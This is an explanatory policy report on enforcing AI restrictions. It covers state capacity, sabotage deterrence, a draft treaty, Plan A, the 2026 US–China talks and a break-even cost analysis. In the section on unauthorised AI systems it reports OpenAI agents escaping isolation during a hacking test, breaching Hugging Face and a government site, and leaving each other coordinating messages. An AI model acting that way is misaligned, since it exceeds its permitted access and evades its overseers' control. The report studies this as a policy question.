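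Countries can be weak to different degrees. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to score the power of state and society in various countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ended with about 3.2 for each, while Colombia reached about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society. The scores largely agree with Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but this is weak confirmation because the AI had probably learned about their book in training. Colombia still shows that a country can have elections, courts and a working tax system even though armed groups have controlled parts of it for decades.

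The economist Samuel Hammond applies the corridor to AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could adopt new customs and care less about privacy, or protect themselves, for example by lining their walls with lead. Or the state could ban the glasses and check people's faces for them. Hammond does not think everyone would agree not to use the glasses, because each person gains by using them whatever others do.

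Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private companies adopt it faster than government agencies and constitutional rights prevent officials from using some of its most intrusive forms. A government that noticed its power slipping would be "tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". If he is right, a country could go straight from one side of the corridor, where the state is too weak, to the other, where it is too strong.

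In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect the state to lose authority if artificial general intelligence (AGI) spreads faster among private groups than within government. They define AGI as AI that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Governments that make full use of AGI could watch and control people more than ever before.

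Whether governments keep control depends heavily on what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, the ease with which a state can see and measure what people are doing. AI could analyse camera footage and payments for the police. It could also help people invent false identities and hide money in complicated financial structures, and billions of AI agents might do too much for any agency to follow. Bullock and colleagues call this an arms race and do not predict who will win. Hammond contributed to both works, so their agreement is not independent support, and neither tests the theory against data.

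### Attacks beyond the capacity of the police

A government could lose control through a rise in ordinary crime. Suppose a published model makes serious attacks easier, so there are more of them but no more detectives. If the police can solve 500 cases a year, they solve half of 1,000 attacks but only a twentieth of 10,000. As the risk of arrest falls, more people try, and the risk falls further. Victims stop reporting attacks because reporting them achieves nothing, so the police know less about who is responsible. Companies pay ransoms or hire their own protection. Eventually the state cannot keep hospitals, payments or electricity running, and people start to rely on whoever can provide these services instead.

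Police in many rich countries already solve only a small share of burglaries and online frauds, yet those countries are not close to collapse. Theft and fraud would probably have to become far more common and more damaging to bring down a government.

Attacks on essential services are more dangerous because damage can accumulate faster than people can repair it. A hospital that needs ten days to recover from each attack loses less than 3% of its working time if it is attacked once a year, but about 70% if it is attacked every two weeks. AI could shorten both the recovery time and the interval between attacks, so the result depends on which shrinks faster. The attacks that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 caused real losses, but none disabled a country's services.

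A pathogen could threaten the state without a long series of attacks. Covid killed millions of people, yet governments kept working and many took on new powers. An engineered disease that killed a much larger share of the population might leave too few nurses, police officers and power-station staff at work.

Hammond also describes how peaceful uses of AI could overload government. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and regulators cannot keep track of a fast-growing economy. Restricting dangerous models would do little to prevent this, because people could do all of it with legal models.

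### Private groups and firms that outmatch the state

An armed group with a powerful model might plan attacks better, avoid the police and take over a city district. Such a group could not rely on a supervised model for long, so a failed restriction would help it. But holding territory also takes fighters, weapons and money. Governments normally have far more of these, and they can use the same models. The danger seems greatest where the state is already weak.

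Hammond expects a slower and mostly voluntary change in richer countries. People would switch to private services because AI had made them better than the government's. As more people left, public services would get worse and companies would set more of the rules. He gives the example of New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in the five years after apps like Uber arrived, and much of the power to regulate drivers passed from a city commission to the companies. In his scenario, by the 2040s much of the United States has become a patchwork of private cities with their own checkpoints, and militias roam the countryside.

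The taxi example shows how fast a regulator can lose part of its role. But New York still has a police force that Uber's drivers have to obey, and running a taxi market is very different from using force.

Hammond presents the scenario as informed speculation, and its early stages have a mixed record. He expected several weakly autonomous AI systems to leak onto the internet by 2027 and infect computers, somewhat like the incidents of 2026. He also thought open models would fall further behind closed ones by 2031, but recently they have trailed by only months. In a later conversation with the Center for Humane Technology, he still expected a great change in how societies govern themselves, but thought it would be "much more compressed in time".

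Some people would not regret a loss of government control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) calls the state a "tragic necessity" and expresses interest in the possibility that AI could one day take over enough of its core functions to make other arrangements possible.

A company could also become too important for a government to overrule. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried sees this as the real issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fried argues that a supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis may hold a veto over what the state does, even if its reasons are good.

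So far the government has been the stronger side. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A judge in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused the company similar relief in April. According to Fried, Anthropic was still shut out of new Pentagon contracts that summer. In June the company also obeyed the Commerce Department's order to cut off foreign nationals, even though this meant disabling its two best models for everyone. Although Anthropic owns a leading model, its offices, staff and bank accounts are still within the government's reach.

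Other states are in a weaker position. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes governments in the Global South that have formal authority over digital systems but do not control the infrastructure behind them. The companies they are supposed to regulate often have far more technical and legal expertise. If such a government relied on a foreign model for tax collection or policing, the developer or the developer's government could disrupt that work by cutting off access.

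Restricting open-weight models could make this dependence worse, because a government that can run a published model on its own computers has an alternative to the big developers. If governments lose control over the technology, firms might therefore be less able to dominate them, although the loss would also help criminals attack them.

### AI systems that act without authorisation

An AI system might also undermine a government without a human attacker. It would have to get around the limits its operator had set, reach other people's computers, copy its weights there, and find enough chips to keep running. It would then have to survive attempts to remove it and do damage that the authorities could not contain.

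Part of this happened in 2026 with OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents taking an internal test of hacking skills got onto the internet in July, although the company had tried to isolate them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately left each other messages and divided up the work. No human told them to do any of this, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

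In June an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Another group of agents took over a German wiki (Nolan, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes agents making nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, and leaving more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites while they worked on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

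These incidents fall far short of a loss of governing capacity. The agents were mostly trying to finish tasks, and there is no sign that they were trying to weaken a government. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), a summary on its incident monitor, reports that no agents left OpenAI's network. OpenAI could therefore stop them by shutting down its own machines, and it quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. The company found no effect on its customers' data or on how its products ran. Australia's government kept working normally, and California was later able to take OpenAI to court.

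The slow detection is more worrying. One OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far the activity went. The company connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and called the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited by CTech. OpenAI says the Reuters account contains inaccuracies but has not specified them.

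Governments found out even later. The Australian authorities did not learn about the Medicare breach for months, a delay the prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI confirmed the German incident only after Reuters had reported it. If agents had been damaging something more important than statistics, officials might have spent those months looking for a human attacker.

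Access restrictions would matter more if people could download a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone could then run agents built on such a model without monitoring, and no company could quarantine every copy. But the agents would still need chips, and a large group would be expensive to run and fairly easy to notice in a data centre.

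### How a state could adapt

States have lost control of a technology before and continued to govern. After strong encryption spread in the 1990s, police could no longer count on reading the messages they intercepted, so they relied more on seized phones, informants and records of who had contacted whom. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that computers made digital surveillance possible but also gave people new ways to undermine governments, and that states had to adjust.

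The comparison is limited because encryption hides information but cannot find a flaw in a hospital's network or help someone make a pathogen. The encryption case is good evidence that a government can lose a fight over software and keep its authority, but it does not show how much damage a government could withstand.

The most direct way to adapt is to make attacks less harmful. Governments can pay for security work on old software, help hospitals keep backups, and watch for new diseases. Hammond thinks speeding up defensive uses of AI may be "our best hope" of making adaptation easier than a crackdown. These defenses also work whether or not the attackers' model is legal.

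Courts and legislatures can make software companies pay for the damage when criminals exploit flaws the companies failed to fix. Companies would then fix more flaws, and their insurers would probably insist on it. Liability does little against attackers who are anonymous, abroad or penniless, but it can improve defences without anyone having to search private computers.

Governments can also use AI themselves. Bullock and colleagues note that US federal agencies had listed more than 1,000 uses by 2023, from fraud detection to crop forecasts. Some historical evidence suggests that better monitoring strengthens states. Hammond cites research on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that railways and telegraphs helped the federal bureaucracy grow because they let politicians monitor distant officials.

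But an agency has to act on what it learns. In one field trial that Bullock and colleagues describe, an AI system identified fake companies, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist. The tax department then responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* points to a similar weakness in regulators, who may be unable to tell whether a company has complied with an order to be transparent.

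A state that adapts too well could become oppressive. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall a self-driving feature that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. If cameras and AI could catch every minor offence like this, strict laws that nobody had worried about would start to matter. This would keep order, but it would move the country towards the despotic side of the corridor.

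Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists several possible futures, including one in which governments take AGI "in their stride". In that future, AI progress hits serious bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up with the leader, and real-world effects arrive slowly, so governments have time to fix their procedures. Recent progress makes serious bottlenecks look doubtful, though the effects on institutions may still be slow.

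### What would follow a failure

If a restriction failed and serious attacks followed, a government would probably try emergency measures even though they came late. It could not recall the weights, so it would target what it could still reach, such as chips, cloud accounts, internet traffic and laboratories. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data that might reveal secret training spread over many sites, though a competent group might disguise them. These measures would affect many innocent people and miss some of the attackers. They might also outlast the emergency. Hammond observes that officials kept and expanded the security measures introduced after September 2001, and turned some against domestic threats.

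People who did not trust the government to protect them would buy protection. Companies would hire security firms, and some neighbourhoods would install their own cameras and checkpoints. Hammond compares this to an airport, where travellers accept searches that they would not accept in a park. Private owners can often impose rules that a constitution would forbid the state to impose. People who could not afford protection would be left with more of the risk. The state would still have a monopoly on force as long as courts could overrule the guards and the police could arrest them, but it would lose that monopoly if the guards could ignore both.

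Some societies would accept more risk, as they already do with road accidents. This can be sensible. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted to the attacks of 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. He cites an estimate that fear of flying led more people to drive, causing about 1,600 additional road deaths in the following year. A country could decide to live with more fraud and data theft rather than search people's computers. Repeated attacks that killed thousands would be much harder to accept, and a government that asked its citizens to do so would probably lose power to one that promised a crackdown.

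## Enforcing restrictions on foreign developers and governments

A government can restrict every developer in its own country and still lose control of the technology, because a foreign company may publish an equally capable model. The United States is in this position now. American companies such as Meta pioneered the open release of weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba have since taken the lead. China would have the same problem if it restricted its own developers while Mistral and Amazon kept publishing their models.

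*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives rough estimates of how soon others would catch up if only some countries paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The first estimate is consistent with 2026 data, when open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 10 months.

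To avoid policing users at home, a government would have to stop the model abroad before anyone published it. It could try economic pressure, threats of sabotage or force, a treaty that halts dangerous training everywhere, or a deal in which the United States and China manage AI development together.

### Economic pressure

A government can block sales of advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to a foreign developer. It can forbid its own companies to supply the developer, and order hosts to take down the developer's models. It can also use secondary sanctions to threaten companies in other countries that deal with the developer. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, might have to choose between serving a Chinese developer and buying American chips.

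None of these measures requires force, and at home they need only orders and licences for exporters, banks and hosts. American pressure can also affect many developers abroad. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so a developer that loses its American suppliers can turn to Chinese ones but to few others.

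Chip controls do more to slow the development of a company's next model than to stop the release of its current one. Moonshot had already trained Kimi K3 by the time foreign governments learned how capable it was, and uploading the weights takes very little computing power. Threats against sites that host the weights mostly take effect after publication, when people already have copies and a Chinese site can keep offering the file.

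Pressure can also alienate countries whose help is needed to enforce a restriction. China dominates production of the rare earths that electronics and weapons makers depend on, and could cut off supplies in return. Allies have a grievance because the June order cut off their businesses and government users from Anthropic's models without any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle powers to keep open-weight models as a hedge against another cut-off. If Washington threatened foreign hosts, it would be asking those countries to give up that hedge.

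### Threats of sabotage and force

If a rival ignores sanctions, a government can threaten to wreck its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a plan partly on such threats. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

One proposed plan includes non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would control exports of AI chips and rule out publishing the weights of models with dangerous skill in virology.

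Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring rival states through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would work without force behind it.

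Deterrence like this depends on knowing when a rival has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's supporters acknowledge. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

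Other critics doubt that sabotage is an effective threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether it could stop a rival's progress. A cyberattack might ruin one training run, for instance, but the engineers could start another. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it. Developers may also learn to keep saboteurs out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

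In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if nobody recommended it, so it is better to make the threats predictable. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it does not make a dangerous project any easier to recognise.

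Mutual sabotage is also poorly suited to open-weight models. Publication is easy to see but leaves little time to act. To prevent the release of Kimi K3 in the 11 days after Moonshot announced it, a cyberattack would have had to destroy every copy the company held. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre could have started a war far more destructive than anything people could do with Kimi K3, so few would have believed a threat to launch one. The proposed red line on virology is more relevant, but Beijing would have to enforce it on Chinese companies.

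### A treaty to halt dangerous training

MIRI's draft treaty would set limits that states can measure and would have inspectors check compliance. It measures the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
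| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. OpenAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120b, so the treaty would bar any company from repeating that training run. The treaty sets its limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

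States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared buildings, where inspectors could monitor it. The drafters accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, but the rule would still affect users as well as developers. Kimi K3's file is 1,560 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Unless someone compressed the model further, nobody could run it at a useful speed outside a monitored building.

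Limits on chips would stop working if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, so each state would have to ban some AI research and punish people who did it. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. If one member suspected another of cheating, enforcement could go through these steps:

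1. The suspected state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The council can send inspectors, who must get access within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members can sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its facilities.

In an emergency, members could skip the earlier steps. They could also use force against countries that had never signed. A state that did so would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The other members would agree not to retaliate.

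These steps would probably work best against small countries. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters try to make up for this by letting both countries use their spies and satellites, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. But if one of the two were caught cheating, the other would have to threaten a nuclear power. The precedents the drafters cite include two attacks on Iran, which has no nuclear weapons: the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed centrifuges, and the air strikes of June 2025.

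The record of nuclear controls is also only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The drafters consider four failures too many for a technology they think could kill everyone if a single state built it. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign a treaty like theirs, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

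### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes how the United States and China could slow AI development without stopping it. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that both countries would first declare where their computing power is, and the whole world would pause new training. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules.

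Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how the two rivals could check on each other. They would control the supply of new chips at the factories and trace existing ones through sellers' records. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. These would go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect, with monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop. A cap on models' capabilities would rise at the same rate for both countries.

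Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, write that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, without a global regulator. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

Companies would also have to publish their algorithms. *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the principle: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one country disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps ban it. Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that companies and countries have less reason to race for an advantage if they cannot keep breakthroughs secret.

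The deal would depend on a threat that the planners call mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could disable or destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own in return. If China broke the agreement by starting a forbidden training run, for example, the United States could wreck the data centres involved, and China would then wreck American ones.

The plan's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 would address foreign releases directly, because it would apply to large companies in every participating country. Those companies could keep releasing open-weight models until then.

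The plan's weak point is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss. Alexander reports an estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but it could do easier things much sooner. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its level each year, then after about 3.8 years the hidden chips could match the result of a training run that had used the other 98.5%. If it falls to a tenth each year, they could do so after 1.8 years. The planners want to slow the improvement of algorithms, but they accept that a secret project would benefit from every new method that others were required to publish.

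The planners do not expect the deal to last forever. Alexander gives two examples of agreements that broke down. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The plan is therefore for the two countries in the deal to pause in the mid-2030s, at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend roughly ten years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

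### Objections to Plan A

Critics argue that Plan A is incomplete because it explains how each side could monitor and punish the other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a practice is banned if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The World Trade Organization has a dispute procedure to keep the stronger country from simply getting its way. Without such a procedure, an argument over a training method could quickly turn into a threat to destroy data centres. A voting rule would be hard to agree on because neither the United States nor China would want other countries to be able to outvote it.

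Kokotajlo replies that the planners debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case.

He may be right about that, but a government also needs a reason to sign. By signing, a leader in Beijing or Washington would give a rival the power to cripple the country's economy, accepting a definite danger in order to reduce an uncertain one from AI. The rival might use this power in a dispute unrelated to AI. A government whose economy depended less on AI chips might even gain by destroying everyone's chips. There is also no clear signal that would justify using the power. Radar can detect a missile launch, but to identify a dangerous training run, governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

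Another objection is that China may not want a deal. The planners expect it to accept a tie because it is losing the race. But the critics put the American lead at only about eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies. Kokotajlo concedes that the case for China joining would be weaker if it caught up. He adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does.

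The critics also worry about privacy, because inspectors would have physical access to the data centres where nearly everyone's AI runs. The plan's ban on keeping records of consumers' conversations applies in full to at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, about a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for uses with no such protection. Another 100 million would have partial protection. The two governments could also drop these protections and keep the rest of the deal.

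Kokotajlo answers that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading models and the public would see less of how they worked. He also says the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. One of the planners accepts that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hopes that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. Governments could therefore slow the race to superintelligence without banning open-weight models, if they were willing to rely on those defences.

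### The talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

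Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but had not discussed a specific definition. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

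The most specific result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

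Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The independent checks seem the most relevant to foreign releases, because they could develop into tests that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights.

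None of the announced results limits training, chips or the publication of weights. The two governments are still competing over hardware, and Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither the MIRI treaty nor Plan A looks politically achievable at present. Plan A's scenario assumes that several shocks like the arrival of Mythos first convince Washington that it has lost control of events.

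A much smaller agreement seems possible. The United States and China could use their new channel to share test results before a company publishes a powerful model, and each could promise to delay the release of its own companies' models if they failed an agreed test. China already has the authority to do this, and Xi has repeatedly said that he wants AI to stay under human control. However, Beijing would be holding back models that win its companies customers around the world, so it might want something in return, such as access to chips.

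### Coercion at home under an agreement

An agreement that stopped dangerous models at their source would remove much of the case for punishing possession, because people would have no new weights to download. It would not affect models already in circulation, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it would create new duties at home, some of which could be very intrusive.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is breaking a research ban like the one in the MIRI treaty. They include rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and undercover officers who try to recruit people for a fake secret project. Inspectors might also check what people ask AI systems to do. Penalties for forbidden research could plausibly include prison. Scher warns that some of these methods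 may prove undesirable.

These measures are so intrusive because tracking chips would miss a lot of research. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. He expects that a ban would still cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law, but he calls this figure speculative.

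| Response abroad | New burdens at home | Domestic measures it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Economic pressure | Rules for exporters, banks and hosts | Few, because people can still get copies from abroad |
| Threatened sabotage | Heavier security at AI companies and data centres | Few, because it would rarely prevent publication |
| MIRI treaty | Monitored chips, research bans, surveillance of researchers | Penalties for possessing future models |
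| Plan A | Tracked chips, inspected data centres, no new open-weight models from large companies after 2030 | Penalties for possessing models trained after 2030, while the deal lasts |
| Shared tests before release | Licences for publishing powerful models | Penalties for possessing models that fail the test |

The MIRI treaty would therefore still bring informants, stings and watchlists into domestic law, but would use them on researchers rather than hobbyists. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, far fewer than the people who download open-weight models. Each researcher might face much closer attention than a hobbyist would under a possession ban, and many would have done nothing to prompt it beyond training in the field.

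Shared tests before release would need the least coercion, because governments would mainly have to supervise companies that publish powerful models. But the tests would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence in private, the danger that most worries MIRI and the AI Futures Project. They would also no longer keep dangerous weights out of circulation once a developer in a third country could match the models that the United States and China were holding back.

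## Weighing enforcement costs against the risk

Before a government adopts any of these measures, it has to judge whether the harm prevented would be worth the cost. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) quantified this trade-off for US homeland security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their book *Terror, Security, and Money*, published the same year, uses the same method.

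### The break-even method

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, calculate the yearly benefit of a security measure as

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × share of the risk removed.

The measure is worth having if the benefit exceeds its cost. Nobody knows the true probability of an attack, so they turn the equation around and ask how likely an attack would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

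break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed).

By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion more a year on homeland security than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart assume that this extra spending removed 45% of the risk, and that older measures and a more alert public removed another 50%. They consider these assumptions generous to the government. They also leave out many costs, such as an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drove to avoid airport queues.

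| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A successful version of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear explosion in a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 every 30 years |

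In the first row, the extra spending would stop 45% of the 1,667 attacks, or 750. At $100 million each, that saves $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was excessive in nearly every realistic case.

Critics say this method fails for rare, extreme events because it multiplies a huge loss by a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well. Mueller and Stewart reply that the problem is how people use the result, because officials often imagine the worst case and then act as if it were certain. They add that anyone who seriously fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one rather than on general security.

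That advice applies quite well to AI. If the main fear is an engineered pandemic, a government should compare a ban on models against both doing nothing and controlling made-to-order DNA more closely.

Mueller and Stewart's estimates of probability apply less well to AI, because they rest on a long record of terrorist attacks. In 2009, terrorism insurance for a $303 million property typically cost $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. No such record exists for attacks with advanced AI models. Mueller and Stewart say that anyone who expects terrorists to become far more destructive must explain why. People who favour tough restrictions answer that models will give small groups skills they now lack, but the evidence for mass harm is still thin.

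### One step up in coercion

Suppose a government already licenses developers and is considering penalties for possession. The figures here and in the later AI examples are illustrative. The penalties would cost an extra $50 billion a year in policing, lost uses and weaker defence. An attack would cost $5 trillion, and the penalties would cut the risk remaining under licensing by 30%. They would break even if the probability of an attack under licensing were 50 ÷ (5,000 × 0.3), or 3.3% a year, which is about one attack every 30 years.

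Officials might also abuse the new powers. If there is a 0.5% chance each year of an abuse that costs $10 trillion, such as the lasting loss of free elections, the expected cost is another $50 billion a year. That doubles the break-even probability to 6.7% a year, or one attack every 15 years.

| Loss per attack | Break-even without abuse | Break-even with abuse |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 83% a year | 1.7 attacks a year |
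| $1 trillion | 17% a year | 33% a year |
| $5 trillion | 3.3% a year | 6.7% a year |
| $50 trillion | 0.33% a year | 0.67% a year |

Penalties for possession are therefore very hard to justify as protection against ordinary cybercrime, but much easier if the threat is a pandemic that could cost tens of trillions.

The 30% figure needs as much scrutiny as the size of the loss. A ban would probably deter casual offenders more than organised groups. Suppose it removes 60% of the risk from casual offenders and 5% of the risk from organised groups. If each kind of attacker accounts for half of the expected loss, the ban removes 32.5% of the total. But if organised groups account for 90% of the loss, the ban removes only 10.5%, and the break-even probability without abuse rises to 9.5%. A ban in one country also does little to stop attackers in other countries.

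Some of the risk may move elsewhere, as people turn to unmonitored services or smuggled chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If a ban removed 40% of the risk but pushed enough people into hidden channels to add back 10%, the net reduction would be 30%. According to the paper, fewer people would turn to hidden channels if a government offered subsidised access to monitored services along with the ban.

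Even a measure that passes the break-even test may be a poor use of the money. Mueller and Stewart cite estimates that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition in poor countries could save 1.5 million lives. A fairer test would compare a possession ban with spending $50 billion a year on backups for hospitals, repairs to old software and surveillance for new diseases. If that spending removed the same share of the risk, it would be the better choice, because it would give officials far less power to abuse.

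Officials can also get the method wrong by neglecting probability. The US Department of Homeland Security often scored potential targets out of 100, with up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80. A government would make a similar mistake if it restricted models based only on capability tests, which measure what someone could do with a model but not how likely anyone is to do it.

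### A restriction that weakens each year

The example assumes that the ban works equally well every year. In practice, people find ways around it, models get cheaper to run, and developers elsewhere publish equivalents. If the ban still costs $50 billion but removes a smaller share of the risk, the break-even probability rises. The table also leaves out the cost of abuse, and including it would double every probability shown.

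| Year | Share removed, if the ban loses a fifth of its effect each year | Break-even | Share removed, if it loses half | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.3% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 24% | 4.2% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 19% | 5.2% | 7.5% | 13% |
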